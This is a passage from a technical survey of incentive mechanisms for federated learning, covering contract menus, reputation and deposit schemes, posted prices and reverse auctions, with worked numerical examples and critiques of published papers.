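The server can do better by shrinking the small contract. Each unit it cuts loses training from expensive devices but saves the server 1 on every cheap device. Since the two kinds are equally common, a unit from an expensive device effectively costs the server 3 rather than 2. Setting 4/√*q* equal to 3 gives a small contract of about 1.8 units.

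| | Server knows each device's cost | Server doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap device's contract | 16 units for 16 | 16 units for 17.8 |
| Expensive device's contract | 4 units for 8 | 1.8 units for 3.6 |
| Cheap device's surplus | 0 | 1.8 |
| Expensive device's surplus | 0 | 0 |
| Server's average profit | 12 | 10.7 |

Hidden costs thus reduce the server's average profit by 1.3. About 0.9 of this goes to the devices with low training costs. The other 0.4 is lost to everyone, because the devices with high training costs skip training that would have been worth more than it cost.

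The server's best menu therefore asks for less than full contribution. If every device holds 16 units of data, an expensive one trains on 11% of them and does exactly what its contract requires, although this would count as defection in Hu and colleagues' game. Even a fully informed server would ask it for only a quarter of its data, because more would cost too much. The server cuts this further to 11% only to make the small contract unattractive to cheap devices. The cut grows as cheap devices become more common. If nine devices in ten are cheap, a unit from an expensive device effectively costs the server 11, and the server asks that device for only 0.13 units.

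### Kang and colleagues' menu for phones

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, applied this idea to mobile devices that train a model for a server such as a base station. Their devices differ in the quality of their data, θ, which the server can't see. A device with better data needs fewer passes over it, so training costs it less. Each contract specifies a processor speed *f* and a reward *R*. A device that accepts one receives

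*R* − (ψ/θ) × ζ*csf*² − *E*

where ψ/θ is the number of passes, *s* is the number of samples, *c* is the number of processor cycles per sample, ζ is a constant for the chip, and *E* is the energy needed to send the update. Running the processor twice as fast halves the computing time but uses four times the energy.

The server wants each training round to finish quickly. Its profit from one device is

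ω × ln(*T*ₘₐₓ − *T*) − *lR*

where *T* is the time the device takes, *T*ₘₐₓ is the longest the server will wait, ω measures how much it values speed, and *l* is the cost to it of each unit of reward.

The menu has to be individually rational and incentive compatible, and the rewards have to fit within a budget. With ten kinds of device, there are ten participation conditions and 90 comparisons between one kind's contract and another's. Kang and colleagues reduce these to ten conditions. If the kind with the worst data is willing to take part, so are all the others, since the same work uses fewer of their resources. If speeds and rewards both rise with data quality, it is enough that no kind prefers the contract just below its own.

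The server can then set the rewards in order, starting with the lowest kind, which it pays exactly its cost. Each higher kind gets the reward of the kind below plus its own cost of running at the higher speed. One line of the published derivation sets every kind's surplus to zero, but the final rewards do so only for the lowest kind. Because the speeds determine the rewards, the server only has to choose the speeds, and standard optimization software can find the most profitable ones. The server needs to know how common each kind is to make this choice, and Kang and colleagues assume it has learned this from earlier tasks.

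Kang and colleagues simulated 100 devices of ten equally common kinds, using the MNIST digits. Each device used 20 samples at 5 processor cycles each, and sending an update took 10 units of time and 20 of energy. The server waited up to 600 units of time and could spend 10,000 on rewards. The paper plots the payoffs of four of the ten kinds. Each of the four got its highest payoff from the contract designed for it, and none lost by taking part. The server's profit fell when the best available data quality was lowered from 98% to 78%, and rose when the devices were divided into more kinds. It was also higher than under a rival scheme in which devices choose their own best response to the server's offer. These results confirm that the menu of contracts works as calculated for devices that follow the payoff formula, but no real owners chose contracts in the simulation.

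Devices are harder to rank from worst to best when they differ in several ways. *Optimization Design for Federated Learning in Heterogeneous 6G Networks* (2023) describes a contract by Ding and colleagues for devices that differ in both training cost and communication delay. Ding and colleagues combine the two into a single score and rank the devices by it.

### Signing without training

A menu of contracts addresses the information the server lacks before a device signs. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court could verify the amount of work afterwards. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the server blacklists a device that misbehaves and refuses to pay it, but it must first detect the misbehavior.

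Their contract makes this difficult, because it fixes the processor speed and takes the number of samples as given. A device that trains on half its samples at half the agreed speed returns its update on time and uses only an eighth of the computing energy. If the server checks only when the update arrives, the device appears to have kept the contract.

In the two-kind example, a server that can't verify training at all would lose everything it spends. Both kinds of device would sign the large contract, collect 17.8 and do no training, so the menu would no longer separate them.

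Imperfect checks are a weak deterrent if a device caught cheating only loses its payment. A cheap device earns a surplus of 1.8 by training, so the server has to catch at least 90% of cheats to keep it honest. An expensive device earns no surplus by training, so it gains by cheating unless the server is certain to catch it.

False accusations add to the problem. Nakamura's detector flagged honest participants about 9% of the time in some tests. At that rate, an honest cheap device would lose on average 1.6 of its surplus of 1.8, and an honest expensive device would expect a loss and refuse to sign, so the server would have to pay both more.

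### Reputation as a filter

A device that cheats one server might simply move on to another. In a scheme designed to prevent this, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Reliable Federated Learning for Mobile Networks*, have servers share records of past behaviour and hire only devices whose reputation exceeds a threshold. A device that cheats then risks future income as well as its current pay. In its basic form, before adjustments for how recent and how frequent the contacts were, the score is

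reputation = (1 − *u*) × good / (good + bad) + γ*u*

where "good" and "bad" count the training rounds in which the device's update seemed reliable or unreliable, *u* is the share of messages that fail to arrive, and γ sets how much benefit of the doubt the device gets for them. With 20 good rounds, 5 bad ones, 10% of messages lost and γ at 0.5, a device scores 0.77. The servers keep the scores on a blockchain, a shared record that no single server can quietly alter.

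The server looks for "lazy" devices that skipped some of their data by comparing each device's reported computing time with the size of its dataset. Secure hardware certifies the time. The comparison would catch a device that finished early, but not one that trained on half its data at half speed.

The simulation doesn't test this check. Four of its ten devices behave well, two deliberately mislabel their images, and four have images of only some digits. A higher threshold made the model more accurate. But the last four devices may be honest, and a filter that excludes them could also exclude the only device with images of sevens. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the tests they use to recognize bad updates works poorly when devices hold different kinds of data.

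New devices start with a score of 0.5, above the thresholds of 0.35 and 0.45 that Kang and colleagues single out. An excluded device could therefore return at once if its owner can easily obtain a new identity.

### Deposits that a failing device forfeits

A deposit puts a device's money at risk from the first task, before it has any reputation to lose. In a scheme by Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, each contract specifies a registration fee and a reward. The server tests the model that the device submits. If the model reaches the required accuracy, the device gets the reward, and otherwise it gets nothing and loses its fee. Its expected payoff is

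θ*eR* − *F* − (*c*/2)*e*²

where *F* is the fee, *e* is effort between 0 and 1, *c* now sets the cost of effort, and θ*e* is the probability of passing. The formula subtracts the fee whether or not the device passes, so *R* has to include any refund.

Suppose *R* and *c* are both 100 and θ is 0.8. The device does best with an effort of 0.8, which costs it 32 and gives it a 64% chance of passing. Its expected reward is 64, so it would pay a fee of up to 32. A device that signs and does nothing loses the fee, but an honest device also fails 36% of the time and then loses both its fee and its effort. Few phone owners would accept that risk, though a company might.

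Tian and colleagues set the reward equal to everything the server earns from a device's model, so the device gets the full benefit of its effort and the server profits only from the fees. By the logic of the two-kind example, however, this reward is the most profitable one for the server only with the best kind of device. Lowering the reward for the other kinds would let the server charge the better ones higher fees. Solving Tian and colleagues' own equations for their ten kinds gives the lowest kind a reward about 10% below the one they state.

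In their experiment on handwritten digits, the ten kinds of device hold between 1,000 and 16,000 images, and the calculated efforts range from 28% to 94% of the maximum. Using their rewards and giving better-paid devices more weight in the average produced a more accurate shared model after one training round than equal rewards did.

The test was weak because the server's images differed from the devices'. Models that scored 93% on a device's own data scored only 46% on the server's, so Tian and colleagues set the pass marks between 23% and 41%. Random guessing would score about 10%. On Hu and colleagues' error curve, training on about 85 well-mixed images is enough to reach 41%. A deposit with such a low pass mark can deter a device from doing nothing, but probably not from skipping most of its data.

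### Paying for the result instead of the work

The server can pay in proportion to measured accuracy instead of setting a pass mark. In *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning*, Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues (2023) study a buyer who hires one supplier to collect data and train a model. They prove that a suitable rate of pay secures the buyer at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what it could earn with full information. If error falls with the amount of data as it does in Hu and colleagues' curve, the paper's formula raises the guarantee to 72%.

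The buyer can test the model on a single example and pay a fixed sum if the model gets it right and nothing if it doesn't. The expected payment still rises with accuracy, but the supplier has to be willing to risk getting nothing.

Paying for accuracy works much less well with a shared model. When seven of the eight devices in Hu and colleagues' system train in full, the eighth improves accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. The server would have to pay it at a rate of about 170 units for perfect accuracy to offset the 0.5 units it could save by defecting. The server's total gain from full training is 25 units. Testing each device's own model avoids this problem but brings back the mismatch that Tian and colleagues found between local data and the server's test.

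A server with no test set can pay devices for agreeing with each other. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks whether two devices' updates move the same number in the model in the same direction, then subtracts how often the devices agree on unrelated numbers, which measures chance agreement. If two honest devices are each right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of the numbers, compared with 50% by chance, and earn the difference. A device that sends random updates earns nothing on average. The method requires an honest majority and treats effort as all or nothing, so it isn't designed to measure how much of its data a device used.

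### Renegotiating during the task

A menu can also fail because the server misjudges how common each kind of device is. In the two-kind example, suppose the server believes half the devices are cheap when nine in ten are. It then earns 13.5 per device, instead of the 14.5 it would earn with the right menu.

In *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning*, Tan, Tang and Yu (2025) let the server correct such mistakes and respond to devices that can't keep their original commitments. The server first assumes that ten kinds of device, which differ in how much data they hold, are equally common. After 25 of 50 training rounds, it revises these estimates from what it has observed and offers new contracts. A device that refuses keeps its old contract. In simulations with 45 devices, the server's payoff was higher than with a fixed contract in all six settings. The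 gain ranged from 0.6% on handwritten digits to 28% on small colour images, in both cases with data spread evenly among the devices.

The right to refuse protects devices but limits what the server can correct. In the example with too many cheap devices, those devices would reject any cut to their surplus, so the server couldn't recover the 1 unit it loses.

Renegotiation can even lower the server's profit if devices expect it. In the earlier case, where both kinds are equally common, this can happen if the server is able to revise contracts after signing but before training. Once a device has signed the small contract, the server takes it to be expensive and would gain about 0.9 by raising its work from 1.8 units to 4 and its pay from 3.6 to 8. A cheap device that foresees this will sign the small contract too, wait for the better offer and earn a surplus of 4 instead of 1.8. The server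 then has to give cheap devices a surplus of 4 on the large contract to get them to sign it at the start, which lowers its average profit from 10.7 to 10. Devices in Tan and colleagues' simulation choose whichever contract pays best at the time, so the simulation doesn't show how much expecting renegotiation would matter.

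## Posted prices for training effort

Under a posted price, the server announces only what it will pay, and each device decides how much to train, whereas a contract fixes the amount of work. Economists model posted pricing as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The server, as leader, works out how the devices would react to each price it could post and picks the price that leaves it best off. Reasoning from the last move to the first like this is called backward induction. It assumes that the server will pay once the devices have trained.

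In Khan and colleagues' version, phones choose how many passes of local training to run based on the base station's rate. In their simulation of five phones, the phones trained more when the rate was higher. Phones with worse connections also trained more between uploads, because uploading took more of their resources.

### Sharing a fixed reward

With a rate per unit of training, the server doesn't know in advance how much it will spend. Zhan, Li and colleagues, in *A Learning-based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, fix the total reward *R* instead and divide it in proportion to the data each device trains on. Device *i* receives

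*uᵢ* = *R* × *xᵢ* / *X* − *cᵢ* × *xᵢ*

where *xᵢ* is the amount of data it uses, *X* is the total for all devices, and *cᵢ* is its cost per unit.

Each extra unit raises the device's share of the reward by (*X* − *xᵢ*)/*X*², so the device keeps adding data until

*R* × (*X* − *xᵢ*) / *X*² = *cᵢ*

If *n* devices have the same cost *c*, each supplies *X*/*n*, and the condition gives

*x* = (*n* − 1) × *R* / (*n*² × *c*)

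Suppose eight devices have a unit cost of 1 and share a reward of 16. (These units are unrelated to those in Hu and colleagues' game.) Each device trains on 7 × 16 / 64 = 1.75 units, receives 2 and keeps 0.25 after costs. No device gains by changing its amount, because the marginal reward is 16 × 12.25 / 14² = 1, which equals the unit cost.

| Devices sharing a reward of 16 | Training by each | Total training | Profit of each |
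|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 15 | 0.06 |

When more devices join, each one trains less, but the total amount of training rises and competition almost eliminates the devices' profit. In Zhan and colleagues' simulations, where costs varied, the average device's profit fell by 94.8% as the number of devices grew from two to ten, even though the server raised the reward. The server's payoff rose from about 3.2 to 7.2.

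These profits are so small that a cost missing from the formula could turn them into losses. Zhan and colleagues treat communication costs as proportional to the data used, but an update is the same size however much data went into it. Each of the eight devices would lose 0.05 by taking part if it also had a fixed upload cost of 0.3.

The server sets *R* by anticipating these replies. In Zhan and colleagues' simulations, *X* units of training are worth 10 × ln(1 + *X*) to the server. Eight identical devices with a unit cost of 1 supply 0.875 × *R* in total, so the server maximizes

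10 × ln(1 + 0.875 × *R*) − *R*

The server does best by offering a reward of about 8.9, which buys 7.75 units of training and leaves it with 12.8, compared with 11.1 if it offered 16.

A slightly higher cost can exclude a device altogether. If seven devices have a unit cost of 1, the eighth supplies nothing once its cost reaches 1.17. Excluding it saves money when all data is equally useful, as Zhan and colleagues assume, but it might be the only device with images of the digit 7. *Incentive mechanism design for semi-asynchronous blockchain-based federated edge learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights each participant's data by its quality, calculated from the accuracy of the participant's local model. That might not help a device with rare data, since its local model could be inaccurate.

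A shared reward makes the devices rivals. Wang (2025), in *Game Theory in Federated Learning*, describes a rule under which each device instead earns more when the others work harder. The rule sets the price per unit of effort at a reward factor λ multiplied by the total effort of all devices.

Suppose there are eight identical devices and effort *s* costs each of them *s*². If λ is above 2/9, each device does best by working a little harder than the others, so effort climbs to the maximum; below 2/9, each does best by working a little less, and effort falls to the minimum. *A Potential Game Perspective in Federated Learning* (2024) finds a similar jump in effort at a critical reward factor, which it identifies as the server's best choice. A server that sets λ slightly too low could therefore lose most of the devices' effort.

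### Paying devices for how often they take part

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive Mechanism Design for Unbiased Federated Learning with Randomized Client Participation*, object to schemes that recruit a fixed group of devices, because the model then reflects only that group's data. They pay every device to take part in a share of the training rounds, chosen at random. Device *n* picks its probability *qₙ* of joining a round and receives

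*Pₙ* × *qₙ* − *cₙ* × *qₙ*² + *vₙ* × (improvement over its own model)

where *Pₙ* is the price the server offers that device and *vₙ* measures how much the device values a better model. The squared term means that each increase in participation costs more than the one before. A device that doesn't value the model chooses *qₙ* = *Pₙ*/(2*cₙ*), so at a price of 1 and a cost of 1 it joins half the rounds.

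Unequal participation would normally bias the model. If one device joins 80% of rounds and another joins 20%, the first has four times as many chances to influence the result. The server corrects for this by dividing each update by the device's probability of joining, so an update from the first device is multiplied by 1.25 and one from the second by five. On average, each device then has the same influence as it would if everyone joined every round.

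The correction makes training noisier, because rare updates arrive with large weights. Luo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's remaining error after *T* rounds. Partial participation adds this to the limit:

(α/*T*) × Σ *aₙ*² × *Gₙ*² × (1 − *qₙ*) / *qₙ*

Here *aₙ* is the device's share of all the data, *Gₙ* bounds the size of its training steps and reflects how its data differs from other devices', and α depends on the learning task. The last fraction is 0 for a device that joins every round, 1 at 50% participation, 4 at 20% and 99 at 1%. The server therefore can't let any device drop out completely. The proof covers only models with a simple, bowl-shaped error function, which excludes neural networks.

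The server chooses the participation rates that make this sum as small as its budget allows, then sets a price for each device that leads it to participate at the chosen rate. It offers more to devices with more data, larger training steps or higher costs. If two devices gain nothing from the model and differ only in that one has eight times the other's cost, the one with the higher cost gets four times the price and joins half as often. It would probably have dropped out under a shared reward.

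Luo and colleagues tested these prices on 40 Raspberry Pis (small, cheap computers), with a laptop as the server. They trained a simple classifier on three datasets and averaged the results over 20 runs. The digits and letters were spread unevenly, and no device held more than six kinds of digit or ten kinds of letter. The table shows how long each scheme took to reach the same accuracy on the same budget.

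| Dataset | Price fitted to each device | Price proportional to data | Same price for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 668 s | 759 s | 871 s |
| Handwritten digits | 411 s | 1,096 s | 1,767 s |
| Handwritten letters | 1,412 s | 1,766 s | 2,645 s |

The fitted prices saved 23% to 77% of the time compared with a single price. (The paper's introduction gives 69% for the digits, but the reported times imply 77%.) The devices' combined payoff was also higher on all three datasets. The researchers calculated the participation rates in advance, so the computers didn't respond to prices themselves. The experiment therefore shows that these rates train a good model, but not that owners would choose them.

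### Why some devices may pay the server

A device that values the finished model has its own reason to train, so the server can offer it less. The price that brings about a given rate of participation is

*Pₙ* = 2*cₙqₙ* − *vₙ* × α*aₙ*²*Gₙ*² / (*Tqₙ*²)

The first term is what slightly more participation would cost the device, and the second is what the device would gain from the better model. If the gain is larger, the price is negative and the device pays the server.

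The table below illustrates this for devices that differ only in how much they value the model. In it, *cₙ* and α*aₙ*²*Gₙ*²/*T* both equal 1, and the budget is one at which a device with no interest in the model joins half the rounds.

| Value placed on a better model (*vₙ*) | Rounds joined | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Receives 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 46% | Receives 0.22 |
| 0.17 | 44% | None |
| 0.3 | 37% | Pays 0.54 |

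The devices that value the model most train least. The server charges them more because they value it, and spends the money on recruiting other devices. The higher charge discourages them from joining. In Luo and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, three of the 40 devices paid the server when the average valuation was moderate, and five did when it was 20 times as high.

The case for charging devices depends on a questionable feature of the error formula. The model error it predicts grows to infinity as any device's participation approaches zero, which implies that a device that wants the model must train, even if it has to pay to do so. But the server could train a usable model on the other 39 devices, and a device that expected to receive this model anyway would rather stay out than pay. To collect payment, the server would have to withhold the model from devices that refuse, and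 Luo and colleagues' game doesn't include that option.

### Prices for privacy and energy

Two schemes from 2026 extend these prices beyond training effort. In *FEDBUD* (Liu and Wang, 2026), each device chooses how much data to use and how much noise to add to its update for privacy. The noise depends on a privacy budget ε, with a higher ε meaning less noise and less privacy. A device that uses *B* units of data has a cost of α*B*² + βε², where α and β are its own unit costs, and receives a share of the reward proportional to log(*B*ε).

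While the device stays within its long-run limits on computing and privacy loss, its best choices are

*B* = √(*R* / (2φα)) and ε = √(*R* / (2φβ))

where φ is the sum of log(*B*ε) over all devices. If the reward quadruples and φ stays the same, the device uses twice as much data and doubles its privacy budget. A device can't see the others' choices, so the algorithm starts with a guess for φ, calculates everyone's replies, updates the guess and repeats until it stops changing.

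Liu and Wang simulated 100 devices training on small colour images. The calculated choices did better than fixed or random ones, but the researchers did not compare them with a rival incentive scheme. When the server put more weight on accuracy, its total payment rose from 38 million to 399 million units, while the model's remaining error fell by only 1.3%.

The logarithm probably contributes to the high payments. The device whose choices the paper plots settles at about 40 units of data and a privacy budget of 21. If the other devices act similarly, it receives about 760 units per round for effort that costs it at most 100. Doubling its data would raise its share by only about 10%, so the server pays mostly for participation and very little for extra effort.

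More choices also make the server's problem harder. In *CoSIFL* (2025), which also takes privacy noise into account, the server has to choose the devices, the number of rounds and the total reward together. Finding the exact optimum takes too much computation, so the server first selects devices by a simpler criterion and then optimizes the number of rounds and the reward.

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Incentive-Compatible AI Training Under Renewable-Energy Constraints* (Varsos, Khalili and colleagues, 2026) models devices that share a limited supply of renewable energy. The devices decide simultaneously how many samples to process. The server rewards devices that stay within their share of renewable energy and fines those that don't take part. Using grid electricity has a high cost. The rewards and fines end once the model reaches a target accuracy.

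The simulation had three devices and lasted ten rounds. No device used grid energy, which is unsurprising because the cost formula multiplies the square of grid energy by 1,000. Devices that chose for themselves reached the 90% accuracy target in as few as five rounds when their energy demands were similar, but never reached it when their demands varied more widely. Devices had less incentive to train once accuracy was fairly high, and their local models became outdated while they were idle.

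Larger fines didn't always increase participation. In a test where one device needed much more energy than the other two, all three trained regularly at a fine of 1, but at a fine of 10 the smaller devices often stayed out and the large one trained less. A fine for staying out also conflicts with individual rationality, because a device may lose money whether or not it trains. Owners who can refuse to enrol would have good reason to.

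### Learning prices when costs are unknown

A server without information on the devices' costs can't calculate how they will respond to a reward, but it can learn from experience. Zhan and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries different actions and gradually favours those that bring better results. The network takes as input the rewards the server offered in the last five periods and how much each device trained. It outputs a new reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network based on the server's payoff.

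In a simulation with two devices, whose unit costs were 1.5 and 4, the learned reward settled near 4.5, the value the server would have calculated with full information. When the lower cost rose from 1.5 to 3.5, the learned reward fell to about 2.5. The method earned the server more than random rewards or repeating the best reward so far. In *Meta-Computing Enhanced Federated Learning in IIoT*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to factory equipment and reward fresh data and quick responses as well as quantity. In their simulations, utility was at least 23.7% higher than under existing schemes with the same budget.

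A server may take far too long to learn its pricing on real devices. Zhan and colleagues plot 200 episodes of learning. Even if each episode required only one task, a server that trains one model a month would need nearly 17 years to complete them. It would have to learn most of its pricing in a simulator, which again requires assumptions about the devices' costs. The devices in Zhan and colleagues' system also learn their replies in a simulator, by playing against each other.

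### The cost of leaving the choice to devices

Posted prices usually produce a different amount of training than a central planner would choose. In the example with eight identical devices, the planner would choose 9 units, the point where another unit is worth no more than it costs. The server gets only 7.75 units when it sets the reward that is best for itself, because it weighs the value of more training against its own payments rather than the devices' costs. The combined payoff is less than 1% below the maximum. With only two devices, competition is weaker and the combined payoff is about 14% below the maximum.

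In *A Reward Response Game in the Federated Learning System*, Jiang and Wu study a game in which a server sets rewards and devices choose how long to train. They prove that when devices choose selfishly, the model's value minus the devices' total cost is at least half of what central control would achieve. The loss can be much larger without a server that sets rewards. Procaccia and colleagues study participants who each collect just enough data to meet their own accuracy needs, and find that a Nash equilibrium can require arbitrarily more data than a coordinated plan.

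### What the server needs to know

These efficiency results assume that the devices' replies follow known formulas. Luo and colleagues assume that the server has each device's cost and the value that device places on the model, and they leave private information to future work. Their prices give devices a strong reason to lie. For example, a device that places no value on the model and has a true cost of 1 would normally join half the rounds and make a profit of 0.25. If it claims a cost of 8 and then joins a quarter of the rounds, as the formula predicts for that cost, its profit rises to 0.94. The server also estimates *Gₙ* from figures that the devices report, so a device could raise its price by exaggerating those too.

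Learned prices don't require devices to report their costs, but the server still has to observe how much each device trained. Under the shared reward of 16, a device that claims 1.75 units of training without doing any keeps its full payment of 2 as profit, eight times an honest device's profit. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, the server can count how often a device sends an update but can't tell whether real training produced it. The correction for bias makes this worse because a fake update from a device expected to participate in only 10% of rounds counts ten times. Privacy prices are equally hard to enforce, because a device that adds its own noise can add more than it reports and still collect the higher payment for low noise.

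## Auctions in which devices name their price

In a reverse auction, each device bids the price at which it will train, and low bids win. The server asks devices for their costs, which it would have to assume if it posted prices itself. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya call the reverse auction the most common type of auction in federated learning.

Suppose the same training would cost four devices 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the server needs two of them. If the server paid winners their own bids, the cheapest device would bid just under 4 instead of 1. Paying both winners the lowest losing bid, here 4, removes this motive to exaggerate, and every device then does best by bidding its true cost. The device with a cost of 2 gets 4 whether it bids 2 or 3.9, and loses the job if it bids more than 4. The device with a cost of 4 could win by bidding below 2, but it would then be paid 2, the new lowest losing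 bid, and lose 2 on the job.

But the server now pays 8 for work that costs the devices 3. If the work is worth 6 to the server, the server loses 2 by buying it, even though the work is worth twice what it costs the devices.

*Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (Singer, 2010) relies on Roger Myerson's theorem that an auction like this is truthful only if a winning device would still win with a lower bid and each winner is paid its critical payment, the highest bid with which it would still have won. The rule for choosing winners therefore determines what the server pays, so to spend less and keep the auction truthful, the server has to choose winners differently.

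### Le and colleagues' wireless auction

In *An Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning in Wireless Cellular network*, Le, Tran and colleagues (2020) study a base station that buys training from phones. In each bid, a phone gives the number of sub-channels (slices of radio spectrum) and antennas it needs for uploads, the accuracy to which it will train its local model, and the energy cost it claims. A phone may submit several alternative bids, but at most one can win.

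To work out its cost, the phone looks for the processor speed, transmission power and local accuracy that use the least energy within the station's deadline. More thorough local training takes more energy per round but reduces the number of rounds. In the simulation, the calculated cost fell when the deadline was longer but rose when phones could use more sub-channels and antennas. The true minimum can't rise in that case, because faster uploads only save energy, so the method probably didn't find the lowest-energy combination.

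The station tries to choose the set of bids with the highest total net value, which is the value it assigns to the promised accuracy minus the claimed cost. The winners' requests must fit within its 100 sub-channels and 100 antennas. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. With 50 phones and one bid each, there are more than 10¹⁵ possible sets.

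Le and colleagues' approximate algorithm combines sub-channels and antennas into one weighted total. It ranks bids by net value per unit of this total and accepts them from the top until one doesn't fit. Suppose the station has 10 units. One phone's bid needs 6 units and has a net value of 9, while two others each need 5 units and have a net value of 6. The algorithm accepts the first bid and stops, for a net value of 9, although the other two together would give 12.

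The next example shows how the station sets payments. It again has 10 units, and each phone needs 5.

| Phone | Value of promised accuracy | Claimed cost | Net value per unit | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 1.2 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 1.0 | 7 |
| C | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | Loses |

If A had not taken part, C would have won in its place. A therefore has to offer at least 0.6 per unit, or a net value of 3, so the highest cost it can claim is 10 − 3 = 7. In general,

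payment = value of promised accuracy − replacement's net value per unit × units needed

The argument that phones do best by claiming their true costs rests on Myerson's two conditions. First, a winner that claims a lower cost still wins, because a lower claim can only move it up the ranking. Second, a winner's payment doesn't depend on its own claim, so A gets 7 whether it claims 4 or 6.9. If A claims 7.5, it falls behind C and loses its profit of 3. If C claims a cost of 2 to overtake B, it wins but gets only 3 for work that costs it 5.

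When phones need different amounts of radio capacity, the formula can set a payment that differs from the true threshold, because the bid that would block a winner isn't always the one that would replace it.

Truthfulness also covers only the claimed cost. If A promised accuracy worth 12 instead of 10, its payment would rise from 7 to 9, so the station has to check the models it receives. Taken literally, the published formula would even reward worse training, because it makes value rise with ε, which elsewhere in the paper is smaller for better-trained models.

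In simulations with 10 to 50 phones, the algorithm produced less total net value than the exact optimum, which Le and colleagues could still compute at this size. They report that the algorithm produced 400% more than a fixed-price scheme, in which the station served phones in order of arrival if their bids covered a set price for radio capacity. The fixed-price scheme recruited more phones and used more of the capacity, but it didn't select the most valuable bids. Its default price was also the lowest that Le and colleagues tried, and it did better at somewhat higher prices, though never as well as the auction. The simulations didn't train a model, so they don't show how much accuracy the auction would gain.

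### Staying within a budget

In the three-phone example, the station pays 14 for work that costs the winners 9. With a budget of 10, the station could cover those costs but not the payments that keep the phones bidding their true costs.

Singer's rule for equally useful devices chooses winners with the budget in mind. The server sorts the bids from lowest to highest and finds the largest number *k* for which the *k*-th bid is at most *B*/*k*, where *B* is the budget. It hires those *k* devices and pays each of them either *B*/*k* or the next bid, whichever is lower. For the devices with costs of 1, 2, 4 and 7, this gives:

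| Budget | Devices hired | Payment to each | Total payment | Devices it could hire by paying only their costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 |
| 28 | 4 | 7 | 28 | 4 |

A server that values two devices' work at 6 can set its budget at 6 and break even. With a budget of 3 it hires only one device, although 3 would cover the costs of two. Hiring all four devices requires a budget of 28, twice what their work costs. Singer proves that the rule always hires at least half as many devices as a server that knew every device's cost could, and that no truthful rule within the budget can guarantee more.

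The guarantee disappears if one device is indispensable. Suppose the model is worthless without images of sevens and only one device has any. The server has to accept whatever that device bids, up to the whole budget, so the device's critical payment is the whole budget and nothing is left for the others. *Budget Feasible Mechanism Design* (2012) notes that even with unlimited computation, no truthful auction can always find the best outcome and stay within its budget.

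When each extra device adds less than the one before, guarantees exist but are weak. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Feasible Mechanisms for Submodular Welfare Maximization in Procurement Auctions*, design an auction that offers each seller the full budget and then keeps lowering its offers. A seller drops out when the offer falls below its cost, so it never has to state that cost. The buyer stays within its budget and never pays more than the work is worth. If extra sellers never reduce the total value, Cui and colleagues prove that, apart from a tiny error,

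value − cost ≥ 0.0877 × best value − best cost

where the right-hand side refers to the best possible set of sellers. This promises a positive result only if the best set is worth more than about 11 times its cost. The auction may do much better in practice, but a server can't count on it.

### A federated auction with several servers

*CARE* (Liu, Chan and colleagues, 2025) extends Singer's rule to several servers that recruit from the same devices. It ranks devices by bid per unit of reputation and limits how many a server can hire from one group, such as those that share a radio channel. In one version the servers pool their budgets, and in the other each spends its own. Both versions are truthful and stay within budget.

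Liu and colleagues simulated 120 devices with 2,000 images each, some mislabelled. The devices' costs ranged from 2 to 6 and were generally higher for those with better data. Each server had a budget between 40 and 80. The researchers then trained real models on the winners' data. The table shows the servers' average accuracy with pooled budgets.

| Images and number of servers | CARE | Adapted earlier auction | Random prices |
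|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 2 servers | 79.7% | 79.6% | 58.8% |
| Clothing, 12 servers | 78.9% | 56.0% | 50.7% |
| Small colour images, 2 servers | 54.6% | 42.2% | 29.6% |
| Small colour images, 12 servers | 52.3% | 31.6% | 23.2% |

The earlier auction was designed for a single server, so Liu and colleagues adapted it by assigning its winners to servers at random. In the test with two servers and pictures of clothing, the adapted auction did almost as well as CARE. CARE's large gains with 12 servers may therefore come mostly from better matching of devices to servers.

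### Buying enough contribution instead of everyone's

Each device in the experiment costs at least 2, so two servers with budgets of at most 80 each could hire at most 80 of the 120 devices, and the rest do no training. This makes sense if extra data adds little. In Hu and colleagues' eight-device game, the server and devices together would do better with four contributors than with eight, and a server can use an auction to hire exactly four.

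The drawback is that devices' costs may be related to what their data contains. In *JSAM*, Xu, Zhang and Huang (2026) study a server that compensates devices for lost privacy from a limited budget. They prove that the server should favour devices whose owners care little about privacy, and that it may exclude those who care most. Their method improved accuracy by up to 15% over selection that represents every device's data equally. But the excluded owners may be the ones with unusual data, such as medical readings.

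An auction can instead count rare data as part of a bid's value. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, hold an auction among vehicles before every training round. The server favours vehicles whose data fills gaps in what the model has trained on so far, and weighs this against their energy use. Their method reached the target accuracy in 20% to 75% of the rounds that other selection methods needed, with 32% to 87% of the energy. The server relies on the vehicles' own reports of what data they hold.

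### Repeated auctions

Tan and colleagues base their payments on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, under which each winner receives its claimed cost plus the amount its participation adds to everyone's combined payoff. In the four-device example, this payment is also 4 for each winner. The rule does not limit total spending, no matter how many times the server repeats the auction.

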